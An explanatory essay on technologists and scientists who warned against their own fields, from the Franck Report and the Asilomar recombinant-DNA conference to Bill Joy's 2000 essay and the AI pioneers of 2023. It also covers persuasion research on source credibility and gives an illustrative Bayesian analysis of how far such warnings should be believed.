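# Technology insiders who warned against their own field, from Bill Joy in 2000 to the AI pioneers of 2023

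## What counts as an insider's warning, and what earlier ones achieved

In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published an essay in the magazine *Wired* warning that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could end the human species. In 2023 several inventors of the methods behind modern artificial intelligence (AI), and several heads of the companies selling it, gave comparable warnings about their own work. Scientists have occasionally warned governments or the public about the dangers of their own field since 1945. The results have ranged from a few angry columns to rules that thousands of laboratories had to follow.

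An insider is someone whose standing, income or life's work comes from the field they warn about. This definition covers people in very different positions, and listeners have reason to treat them differently.

### Four kinds of insider

Pioneers who have left are people who helped build the field and no longer draw a salary from its companies. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI systems, resigned from Google in May 2023 and then spoke freely about the risks. Critics cannot easily accuse such people of ignorance or of advertising. The usual complaint is that they speak late, after they have had their careers and received their honours. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, roughly fits this group, though he stayed at his university and continued his research.

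Warnings from executives still in post are stranger. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis co-founded and runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded a competitor, Anthropic, where he is chief executive. Each of them can decide to slow at least one company, which a retired professor cannot do. Each also stands to gain a great deal if his company does not slow down, so listeners wonder why he has not stopped.

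An employee sees evidence that outsiders never see, and can be fired for talking about it. Few employees are famous, and many owe their employer confidentiality, so the public often has to take the most important part of their warning on trust. The scientists who protested from inside the American atomic bomb project in 1945 were employees in this sense.

Joy himself is the model of the eminent technologist from an adjacent field. His reputation came from software and computer design, which bears on robotics but hardly on genetics. A name like his gets an essay read, and it leaves every geneticist free to reply that the author has misunderstood genetics. On a strict reading of the definition he was an insider for only part of what he warned about. (Psychologists have tested some of these intuitions about listeners in experiments on credibility.)

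### A scale for what follows

A warning's follow-through, meaning what it leads to, can reach five levels, ordered roughly from least to most burdensome for other people.

1. Attention. Newspapers had mostly ignored recombinant DNA, which is DNA that biologists splice together from different organisms, until the specialists met in 1975 to discuss its dangers. According to Time's *Doomsday*, scare headlines followed.
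2. Published replies. Someone takes the trouble to answer in print, as Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, did when the mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to help with missile research.
3. Organisations. The Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from rival states discuss nuclear weapons, have met since 1957.
4. Money. After the 1975 meeting the European Molecular Biology Laboratory built a high-containment facility in Heidelberg, whose history Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, have reconstructed.
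5. Binding rules. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that its grant holders had to obey.

A warning need not reach these levels in order. The biologists of 1975 had interim rules one day after their meeting ended, before most of the public had heard of the subject. A high place on the scale also does not mean that the outcome was good. The Heidelberg facility was obsolete soon after it was built, because governments had relaxed the rules that made it necessary.

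### The atomic scientists, 1945 to 1957

Some of the people building the atomic bomb secretly warned their government about it before it was used. In June 1945 seven scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, completed the Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called the Franck Report by historians. They predicted that the bomb could remain a secret American weapon for a few years at most, since scientists elsewhere knew the underlying facts, and that an arms race was certain unless states agreed on international control. They asked the government to treat decisions about the bomb as a matter of long-range policy, with that agreement as the main goal (quoted in Vaynman 2005). They also opposed dropping it on an inhabited city and, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, wanted a demonstration first.

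In the preamble to *The Franck Report* (1945), the scientists wrote that they "do not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". Every insider since has faced the same difficulty. Knowing how a technology works gives a person much less authority on what a state should do about it than on what it can do, and policy is usually what the insider most wants to change.

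Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. On 21 June the committee advising President Truman reaffirmed that it saw no alternative to using the bomb, and American aircraft dropped two in August. The public could not read the report until early 1946, after officials had insisted on cutting some passages. The prediction held up well (the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949), but the warning did not reach even the first level of the scale while it could still affect the decision.

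After the war, the physicists addressed a wider audience. Eugene Rabinowitch, a member of Franck's committee, co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto signed by Albert Einstein, shortly before his death, and nine other intellectuals, most of them scientists. It called on governments to settle their disputes without war and on scientists to meet and assess the danger. Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met for that purpose in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. In *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, Sundaram (2023) counts the *Bulletin*'s Doomsday Clock and the founding of the Pugwash conferences among the moments that tied the study of existential risk to scientists.

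The atomic scientists' warnings led to lasting organisations, but not to the international control that Franck's committee had put first. Writing sixty years later, Vaynman found that the control of fissile material and the restraint of the arms race were still unsettled. Governments signed treaties on nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but the scientists' influence on them is hard to separate from everything else that moved governments. Joy drew on this history at length in 2000.

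### Norbert Wiener's refusal, 1947

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had designed a prototype automatic anti-aircraft gun during the war, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. When another scientist later asked him for a paper that would be useful in work on controlled missiles, he declined and published his reply in the *Atlantic Monthly* in January 1947. In it, he announced that he would no longer publish work that might do damage in the hands of militarists, but he asked nothing of the government.

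Wiener's letter shows the weakness of his refusal. He told his correspondent, who was free to request the paper elsewhere, that it belonged to a government organisation and could be sought there (Wiener, 1947). Fenwick, writing in the Trotskyist newspaper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility", and said Wiener recognised this himself. Nobody could doubt Wiener's sincerity, since he was giving up something of his own. But missile research relied on many people and could go on without him, and his refusal led only to published replies.

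### Recombinant DNA: a halt that held

The biologists of the 1970s did better, and how they did it is unusually well documented. The most detailed account is Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson issued the eventual rules as director of the NIH, so he is hardly neutral.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial genes. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned to object that the hybrid might get into *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, which also lives in the human gut. Berg consulted colleagues and put off that part of the experiment. Two years later Herbert Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire about an enzyme that made it easy to splice DNA from different sources. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to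 look into the hazards, and the academy gave the task to Berg.

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists to defer two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The group also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The request was narrow and had a foreseeable end, and the signatories included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique. They were pioneers still working in the field, and like executives they could stop some of the work themselves. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers'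 Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

About 150 scientists then met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg had final say over the guest list. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. The debate was bad-tempered at times. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the pause lifted without the strict categories that one working group proposed. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the rules. By Fredrickson's account, this frightened the scientists into uniting. The organisers wrote through the night, and the next morning the biologist Sydney Brenner pressed for a vote on whether work should resume with safeguards. Nearly everyone agreed that it should.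 Four or five people voted against the statement as a whole, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he had not seen the wording.

The agreement rested on a technical idea as much as on goodwill. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg and his fellow organisers proposed matching containment to estimated risk. They described four levels, from laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench up to airlocks, showers and filtered exhaust air. For the riskier work they added biological barriers, using bacteria and carrier DNA so weakened that they could barely multiply outside the laboratory. They wanted a few experiments postponed, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or with toxin genes. Biologists who accepted the scheme could go back to most of the work they wanted to do, which must have made it easier to accept.

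The day after the conference, the new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. On 23 June 1976, NIH (1976) replaced it with full guidelines, stricter than the Asilomar terms, for its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, some 25,000 recipients in all. The Congressional Research Service (1982) pointed out that the guidelines were not law, though other federal agencies later agreed to require them of the researchers they funded. Companies spending their own money could choose whether to comply, but university laboratories that depended on federal grants had little choice.

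Several things made this easier than it would be in most fields. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Connecticut Public (2025) that very few people were doing such work at the time. The NIH paid for most of it and could withhold the money, and the researchers were already used to taking direction from NIH committees.

### What critics object to

The most common objection is that the scientists kept control of the decision. It began at the conference, where the activist group Science for the People issued an open letter demanding public participation and a longer moratorium. The signers included molecular biologists, but the meeting never formally discussed the letter. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

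Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha developed the argument forty years later in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They argue that the organisers narrowed the question to the risk that molecular biologists felt competent to handle, an accidental escape from the laboratory. The organisers kept ethics and biosecurity off the agenda and did not take up the deliberate release of modified organisms, which became the main dispute once companies began to sell engineered crops. The people who wrote the recommendations also had the most to gain from permissive ones.

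The evidence for this is fairly strong, because much of it comes from the participants. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later explanation that researchers feared a public debate would place "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology. Fredrickson's story of the lawyers' evening also supports it. The objection applies less to the 1976 guidelines than to the conference, since the NIH spent sixteen months on them, held public meetings, and consulted people from law, ethics, consumer affairs and environmental work. Still, the NIH also funded the research that the guidelines covered.

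Commercial interests were also involved. Stanford filed a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer's commercial efforts led to the founding of Genentech in 1976, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. In an interview that Cassata and de Chadarevian cite, the Zürich biologist Charles Weissmann said some Europeans suspected the Americans of creating a "closed shop", in which they explored their first results while a moratorium kept others out. Weissmann did not vouch for the charge. But a pause that everyone observes favours whoever is ahead when it begins, so even a sincere signatory may profit from it.

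Asilomar nearly failed if its aim was to keep legislators away. Kennedy held his first hearings two months later. He then sponsored a bill for a federal commission that would license and inspect laboratories and, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, fine violators up to $10,000 a day. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) reports that the bill died in a House committee, partly because of a feud between two chairmen, and that New York's governor vetoed a restrictive state bill in 1977 after fierce lobbying by biologists. The lobbyists included Norton Zinder, who had signed the 1974 letter.

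By then some of the signatories wished they had never begun. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", and Berg wrote to a senator in 1977 that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". The NIH substantially relaxed the rules from the end of 1978, as experience suggested the dangers were small. Imperiale has come to think that researchers should not be the only ones to decide such things. He also finds it hard to imagine another Asilomar, now that the tools are cheap and almost anyone can get them.

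## Why a warning from inside a field is believed

The molecular biologists who asked for a halt in 1974 had two advantages. They knew better than anyone else what the new technique could do, and they were proposing to stop experiments that some of them wanted to carry out themselves. Insiders who get a hearing usually have both advantages to some degree. They know the field, and they appear to have something to lose by speaking.

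Listeners believe insiders because they know the field, and because a warning that hurts the speaker is more likely to be frank, since people rarely make up claims that harm themselves. Lawyers call such a claim a statement against interest, and American courts sometimes admit one from an absent witness whose other remarks they would exclude as hearsay. But a speaker's willingness to be harmed is at best evidence that he believes what he says, and people have given up careers for beliefs that turned out to be wrong.

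### Experiments on speakers and their motives

In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. Some subjects read an interview in which a convicted criminal argued for either stricter or more lenient courts, while others read the same arguments from a respected public official. The criminal failed to persuade readers when he argued for leniency, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stricter courts. Textbooks still use the result. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* cites it to show that people trust a speaker who has nothing to gain.

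The criminal started with almost no credibility, so he had a lot to gain by arguing against his own interests. The experiment is weaker evidence of how much a famous scientist, who already has plenty of credibility, can gain by doing the same. It is probably a better guide to how people hear a company executive.

In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken separated two suspicions a listener may have. Wood describes the experiment in her master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978). Subjects read about a small town in the American West where the main employer was polluting the river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk its finances, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. He took the same side in every version, but the experimenters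 varied what subjects knew about him and his audience.

Some subjects learned that the lawyer had past ties to environmental groups, or to industry. This led them to suspect knowledge bias, a one-sided view of the facts that comes from a speaker's background. In some versions he spoke to company workers, and in others to environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. The audience led subjects to suspect reporting bias, a speaker's unwillingness to state frankly the facts he knows.

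Subjects thought the lawyer with the environmentalist past was sincere, but he persuaded them less than the lawyer from industry did. When he was telling environmentalists what they wanted to hear, subjects also doubted his sincerity, and he was again less persuasive. The researchers attributed this to how listeners explain a speaker's position. Listeners give the facts less credit if his background or audience already accounts for his position, but see the facts as the most likely reason for it if both should have pushed him the other way.

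This explanation implies that an insider's warning won't convince everyone, because its effect depends on what the listener expected. People who assume that inventors overrate the benefits of their inventions will find an inventor's warning surprising, and therefore convincing, but those who assume that inventors overrate the power of their inventions will hear it as the usual exaggeration. Similarly, an executive's warning sounds costly to people who think that fear drives customers away, but it sounds like advertising to people who think that fear attracts investors, as many critics of AI executives did after 2023.

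Readers of an open letter also know that it is meant to persuade them. According to Macmillan's social psychology textbook, people are harder to convince when they know in advance that someone wants to change their minds on an issue they care about. The book also describes a 1962 experiment by Walster and Leon Festinger, in which subjects overheard a recording of two graduate students, presented as a live conversation in the next room. Subjects changed their opinions more if they believed the students didn't know anyone was listening. If the same is true of warnings from insiders, a leaked internal memo may convince people more than a public appeal with the same content.

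### A follow-up that nearly failed

In her thesis, Wood tested how general the 1978 result was. She recruited 487 female psychology students, set aside 120 who had no opinion on whether to restrict pornography on campus, and had 288 of the rest read two interviews with a student called Jim. In one interview, Jim came out strongly for or against freedom of speech, though a control group learned nothing about his background. In the other, he argued against the reader's position on restricting pornography.

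Readers judged Jim less biased when he argued against type, and they thought factual evidence had influenced him more. These inferences about his motives matched the theory's prediction. However, the overall difference in readers' own opinions between conditions did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (F = 2.57, p ≈ 0.08). Neither version of Jim was reliably more or less persuasive than the Jim without a background.

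Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Wood writes in her results that readers changed their opinions more when Jim said what they expected, but in her discussion she writes that they changed them more when he said something unexpected. The sentence in the results may be a slip, since the discussion fits her theory and she calls the study a replication. Even so, it is a weak replication at best. She also names two earlier experiments, by Koeske and Crano (1968) and McPeek and Gross (1975), that did not produce all the predicted effects. Koeske and Crano found that a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker about whom people had no expectations.

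In Wood's data, readers remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when he argued against the position expected of him. Wood suggests that they did not care much about the issue and relied on his apparent lack of bias instead of following his reasoning. Eagly and Chaiken had found the opposite in 1975 with topics closer to students' lives, venereal disease and the job market. If Wood's explanation is right, people who find a technology remote may remember that a famous scientist is worried about it but not much about why.

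### How large the effect is, and how long it lasts

Research on source credibility in general goes back further and has firmer results than research on arguing against one's own interest. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people articles on several issues and varied only the source. One article, which argued for selling antihistamines without a prescription, was attributed either to a medical journal or to a popular magazine. Readers at first discounted articles from untrustworthy sources, but over time they tended to forget the source, and their distrust faded.

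*The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) pooled 54 data sets from experiments that told some people a message came from a credible source and others that it came from a dubious one. All the studies measured attitudes at least twice, with the later measurement about two weeks after the message on average. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, a later paper, gives the pooled effect immediately after the message as 0.35 or 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model. With an effect of this size, a random reader of the credible version would be more convinced than a random reader of the dubious version about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if credibility made no difference.

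That advantage is modest, and it may be smaller outside the laboratory. Kumkale and colleagues included only studies whose subjects had noticed the difference in credibility, but many people do not know who a given computer scientist is.

They also found that credibility mattered most when people had little ability or motivation to think the message through, had no existing attitude, and could not form one from the content. In those conditions its effect faded quickly. Most people are in roughly this position when they first meet a warning about an unfamiliar technology. An eminent name should help a great deal in the first weeks and much less once people have made up their minds or moved on to something else.

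Other reviews point to a similar or smaller effect. *The effect of source expertise*, a systematic review of health claims on social media, combined 16 estimates from 10 papers and put the effect at 0.20 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 0.39. The individual results varied enormously. Groups of experts did not differ significantly from single experts, so adding signatures to a warning may not make it more persuasive. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of research and concluded that credible sources are usually more persuasive, but that credibility can sometimes make a message less persuasive. *The persuasive effects of source credibility* (Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt, 1978) reported two experiments in which credibility helped, hindered or made no difference, apparently depending on listeners' initial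 opinions. One explanation is that people who already agree with a speaker think up fewer arguments of their own when they trust the speaker to make the case.

All these experiments used short messages on ordinary subjects. Later experiments used warnings about AI and are a better guide to the response in 2023.

### How far a listener should believe a warning

What listeners do is one matter, and whether they are right to do it is another. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, helps with the second. It compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

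odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

Suppose, using invented numbers to illustrate the reasoning, that a listener thinks a technology has a 10 per cent chance of being seriously dangerous. A pioneer who loses by speaking would have a 30 per cent chance of warning if the danger were real and a 5 per cent chance if it were not. Across 1,000 such technologies, each with one pioneer, the pioneers would warn about 30 of the 100 dangerous ones and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Of these 75 warnings, 30 would be correct, so a listener who hears one should raise the probability of danger from 10 to 40 per cent.

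An executive who may gain by speaking would also warn with probability 0.30 if the danger were real, but with probability 0.20 if it were not. He would warn about 30 of the 100 dangerous technologies and 180 of the 900 harmless ones. Only 30 of his 210 warnings, about 14 per cent, would be correct, so a warning from him should barely raise the listener's estimate of the danger from the initial 10 per cent.

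| Speaker | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer who loses by speaking | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 40% | about 8% |
| Executive who may gain by speaking | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | about 14% | about 9% |

In the example, both speakers are equally likely to warn about a real danger, and the executive need not be lying. They differ only in how often each would warn when there was nothing to fear. A perfectly honest person who warned about everything would have a ratio close to 1, and listeners could ignore him. Showing that an executive profits from his warning therefore mostly returns listeners to what they believed before. It does not show that the warning is false, so they still have to look at the arguments.

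On the table's figures, 70 per cent of pioneers would say nothing even about a real danger. One person's silence is therefore only weak evidence that there is no danger, though the silence of a great many could be strong evidence.

### Who speaks, and who persuaded whom

In a large field, the existence of a warning is almost no evidence of danger, because somebody is always worried. Among 1,000 pioneers looking at the same technology, the earlier figures imply that about 300 would warn if the danger were real and about 50 would warn if it were not. Fifty distinguished scientists can produce an impressive open letter, so the public would see a warning in either case. The share of the field that warns is more informative, because 30 per cent and 5 per cent are far apart.

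Open letters are a poor way to measure that share because they list the people who signed but seldom include the number who refused or were never asked. A survey of the whole field measures it better, if the people who answer resemble those who do not. Journalists make the problem worse because they have good reason to call the scientist who will say something alarming and little reason to call the 950 who would rather continue their work.

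Selection can also happen much earlier, when people choose a career. Someone who enters a field because he believes it will transform the world had that belief before he had any inside knowledge, and his later warning may only repeat it. But people who think a technology is dangerous may refuse to work on it, which leaves the field to those who are less worried, so a warning from one of them deserves more weight. Which effect is stronger varies by field.

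Counting warnings can also mislead if the witnesses are not independent. On the invented figures, one pioneer's warning raises belief in the danger to 40 per cent. A second pioneer who reached the same conclusion separately would raise it to 80 per cent, and a third to 96. But if the second signed only because the first persuaded her, and would have done so whether or not the danger was real, belief should stay at 40 per cent.

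Most real cases lie in between. A colleague who checks an argument before accepting it adds some evidence, because she might have found a mistake. If, after checking, she would sign with probability 0.8 when the danger was real and 0.4 when it was not, her signature would raise belief in the danger from 40 to about 57 per cent.

Ordinary listeners seem to sense that agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from independent sources. The Macmillan textbook cites Goethals and Nelson (1973), who found that on questions of fact, people gained more confidence when someone unlike themselves agreed with them, apparently because similar people might be relying on the same faulty information. By that test, the seven members of Franck's committee were closer to one witness than to seven, since they worked at one laboratory and produced one text. Agreement among people who reassure the public also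 counts for less, since they talk to one another too.

### Building a technology and forecasting its effects

Critics of insiders often object that knowing how to build a technology doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on society. An engineer may know exactly how a system works but have no special insight into how companies will sell it, how armies will use it or how quickly governments will react.

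The best-known evidence on expert forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living to estimate the probabilities of future events. He then compared tens of thousands of their forecasts with what happened over about two decades. Specialists did little better than well-informed people from other fields, and simple statistical rules that extended past trends beat both. Experts who explained most things with one big idea did especially badly on long-range questions in their own speciality. The experts whom the media consulted most tended to be more overconfident.

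A prominent scientist with one overriding fear resembles the forecasters who did worst in Tetlock's research, but the comparison is imperfect. Tetlock studied commentators and advisers, and mostly asked them about things like elections, growth rates and wars within the next several years. He did not test whether engineers can foresee what their own machines will be able to do, and there is no track record of forecasts about human extinction to check.

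Defenders of insiders can reply that most warnings combine a technical claim with a social one. A scientist who says that machines will soon be able to do a certain thing, and that this will lead to disaster, may still be the best available judge of the technical claim, at least for the near future. There is some evidence for this. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked AI specialists and people with strong records in forecasting tournaments about future progress in AI. The specialists gave about a 9 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the forecasters gave about 2 per cent. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists were closer, but they too had greatly underestimated progress.

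The earlier warnings do not fit neatly into this division of labour. Franck's committee disclaimed authority on international politics but predicted the arms race correctly. The biologists of 1974 seem to have overestimated a hazard inside their own laboratories, which they should have understood best. Their mistake is partly excusable, because they had asked for time to evaluate the risk and had not claimed to know its size. Still, it suggests that listeners should ask what an insider has measured or tried, even on technical questions.

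### Why the cost is hard to read

The pioneer in the invented example is convincing because speaking out hurts him, so he would seldom do it without cause. In real cases, outsiders have trouble telling how much a warning hurts the person who gives it. The harm is fairly easy to judge for an employee who may lose her salary and face a lawsuit, but harder for a wealthy founder or a retired professor, who risks little money.

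An insider who warns against his own field may be risking his reputation, which can matter more than money to someone who already has enough. Former colleagues may resent him for attacking their work, or decide that he has lost his judgment. He may also have to admit that he spent his life on something harmful. But a warning can also bring attention, invitations and credit for having a conscience, which a person near the end of a career may value more than another research prize. An outsider who sees only the public side cannot easily tell whether he gained more than he lost.

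Reputation works best as a guarantee when events can prove the speaker wrong in his lifetime. A scientist who predicts a particular accident within five years risks much more of his reputation than one who says that something terrible may happen this century, since no quiet decade will refute the second prediction. The vaguer warning may still be true, because some dangers are distant and hard to date.

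Speaking out also becomes less risky as more people do it. The first scientist to give a warning may look like a crank, while the hundredth joins a list of respected names and may even feel some pressure to sign. Later signatures are therefore weaker evidence than early ones, even though each one makes an open letter look more impressive.

Insiders' actions are usually easier to judge than their statements. Wiener and Berg both held back their own work, and Berg did so three years before he asked other biologists to stop theirs.

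## Bill Joy's essay of 2000 and how it was received

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), Joy wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop making software more reliable if he came to believe that this work made the world more dangerous, and added, "I can now imagine such a day may come." But he gave up none of his work when he published the warning, and he stayed at Sun as chief scientist, so readers had to judge him on his reputation and his arguments.

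### What Joy knew at first hand

Joy's reputation came from software that other programmers relied on. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s he began sending out programs he had written, and they grew into Berkeley Unix, a version of the Unix operating system. So many people wanted it that he never finished his doctorate. In the early 1980s he joined the other founders of Sun, where he helped design three families of microprocessor and co-wrote the specification of Java, a programming language whose programs run on many kinds of computer. (Some accounts make him the inventor of Java, but James Gosling led its design.)

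In 1997 President Clinton appointed Joy co-chairman of the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee. The post gave him access to the government, though according to Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, the committee's purpose was to speed up the development and adoption of information technology. Joy says in the essay that he had raised his worries twice at events of the Aspen Institute, which brings prominent people together to discuss public questions, and had proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences add them to its work with the Pugwash conferences.

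Joy had not worked in any of the three fields he warned about. He wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, and he entered the argument "as a generalist". He relied on other people for most of his technical premises. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told him in a hotel bar in 1998 that humans would become robots or merge with them. Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher, had written that robots would eventually succeed humans. Joy learned about nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom, from the books of Eric Drexler, who had popularised it in the 1980s.

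Joy's views on nanotechnology had already changed twice. In 1989 he told a conference that scientists could not ignore its ethical side. Physicists then persuaded him that it would not work soon, if at all, and he turned to other things for a decade. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics built from single molecules were now practical, and he became alarmed again. Joy was honest to tell this story, but it shows how much his alarm depended on the people he talked to.

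He did have long experience of how fast computer chips improve. Until 1999 he had expected progress to run into physical limits in about 2010. He now thought molecular electronics could sustain it for another 30 years, and that by 2030 manufacturers could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. This matches the usual rule of thumb that computing power doubles every 18 months, which gives 20 doublings in 30 years, or an increase of just over a millionfold. But even in this area, he expected the extra 20 years of progress largely because of Hasslacher's news.

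### The argument and the request

Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics share a danger that earlier weapons lacked, because engineered organisms, molecular machines and robots could copy themselves and keep spreading if they escaped. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but he expected small groups to need only knowledge to misuse the new technologies, a danger he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were developing these technologies for profit, outside the government laboratories that had built the bomb. He rejected emigrating into space because emigrants might take the problem with them, and he rejected building defensive shields because a nanotechnological shield might attack the living things it was meant to protect. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant giving up the technologies that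 were too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

To enforce this, he wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale and covering companies and computer networks. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it. He was encouraged that the United States had given up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, before the international convention of 1972. He did not mention that the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme.

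Joy admitted that inspectors would find it hard to separate forbidden work from legitimate work, and that people would resent the loss of privacy. He did not say which experiments should stop, or for how long, so even a nanotechnologist who fully agreed with him would not have known what to cancel. Berg's group had named two types of experiment in 1974, and any biologist could tell whether her own plans were among them.

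### How Joy used his position

Joy included his own unease in his argument. He wrote that he might be building tools for "the technology that may replace our species", and that this made him "very uncomfortable". He had spent two decades trying to make computers reliable, with much less success than he wanted, and he concluded that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things. His engineering experience lends weight to that conclusion, but the conclusion also gives a reason to doubt his warning, because people who cannot build dependable software may also fail to build a robot that can copy itself.

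Much of the essay is memoir. Joy recalled a childhood of science fiction and mathematics, and nights spent programming, then wrote that he trusted it was clear he was "not a Luddite". In terms of the experiments on credibility, he was telling readers that his background should have inclined him to favor technology.

Joy took a greater risk in quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. Even so, he saw some merit in a passage by Kaczynski arguing that people might drift into such dependence on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. Joy had found the passage in a book by Kurzweil, which doesn't name Kaczynski as its author until the next page. He began handing friends the book and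 watching their reactions when they found out who had written the passage. Critics used the quotation against him. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* complained that sensationalists, "or perhaps Sun's business rivals", had pounced on it.

Joy also compared technologists with the physicists who built the atomic bomb, especially J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work at Los Alamos. In Joy's account, the physicists began because they feared a German bomb and continued after Germany's defeat mainly because the project had momentum. By 1948 Oppenheimer was saying that physicists had "known sin". Joy wanted his own colleagues to consider the consequences of their work earlier. The comparison gives Joy some authority he had not earned, because Oppenheimer had directed the making of the bomb, while Joy had made nothing that could copy itself in the physical world.

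John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, pointed out another difference. The public already feared nuclear weapons when Oppenheimer spoke, because it had learned of them from Hiroshima, but hardly anyone knew what nanotechnology was. They wrote in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001) that raising concern about it required "a good deal of shouting just to get attention".

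Joy wrote that warnings about the three technologies had existed for years, but few people had heard them because "there is no profit in publicizing the dangers." The remark also gives readers a reason to trust him, since a computer company has little to gain from frightening the public about machines. It leaves out the other rewards of a warning, such as fame for the writer and sales for the magazine.

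Some acquaintances told Joy that experts had said it all before and that universities were full of bioethicists who studied such things. He asked in reply whether any of that work had reached people. This is probably the best defence of a famous generalist, who may add nothing to the evidence but may reach people who have never read a bioethicist.

### A week of broadcasts

Joy's essay brought him wide media attention within days of publication. *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*, a brief article about Colorado's technology celebrities, reports that between 13 and 17 March 2000 he appeared on National Public Radio, Charlie Rose, CNN, Good Morning America, CNBC, Fox News and Canadian television. It also quotes how newspapers introduced him. The Seattle Times mentioned his "long-held computer-industry-guru status", The Washington Post called him "a respected creator of the Information Age",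 and The New York Times called him "an unlikely new doomsday prophet". All three phrases describe Joy himself, and the last shows that he was news because such a warning was unexpected from him.

Charles Gibson, the presenter, told viewers of Good Morning America that people were comparing Joy's article with the letter Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt in 1939 about the atomic bomb. Virginia Postrel, a columnist and editor, traced the comparison to Joy, who had made it in an interview with The Washington Post. In Reason's *Joy, to the World* she added that Einstein had not advised Roosevelt to renounce the bomb. Einstein's letter in fact encouraged a government to begin the kind of research that Joy wanted governments to restrain.

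Reason and the Colorado article both put the length of Joy's essay at 20,000 words. It has about 11,000, including the notes.

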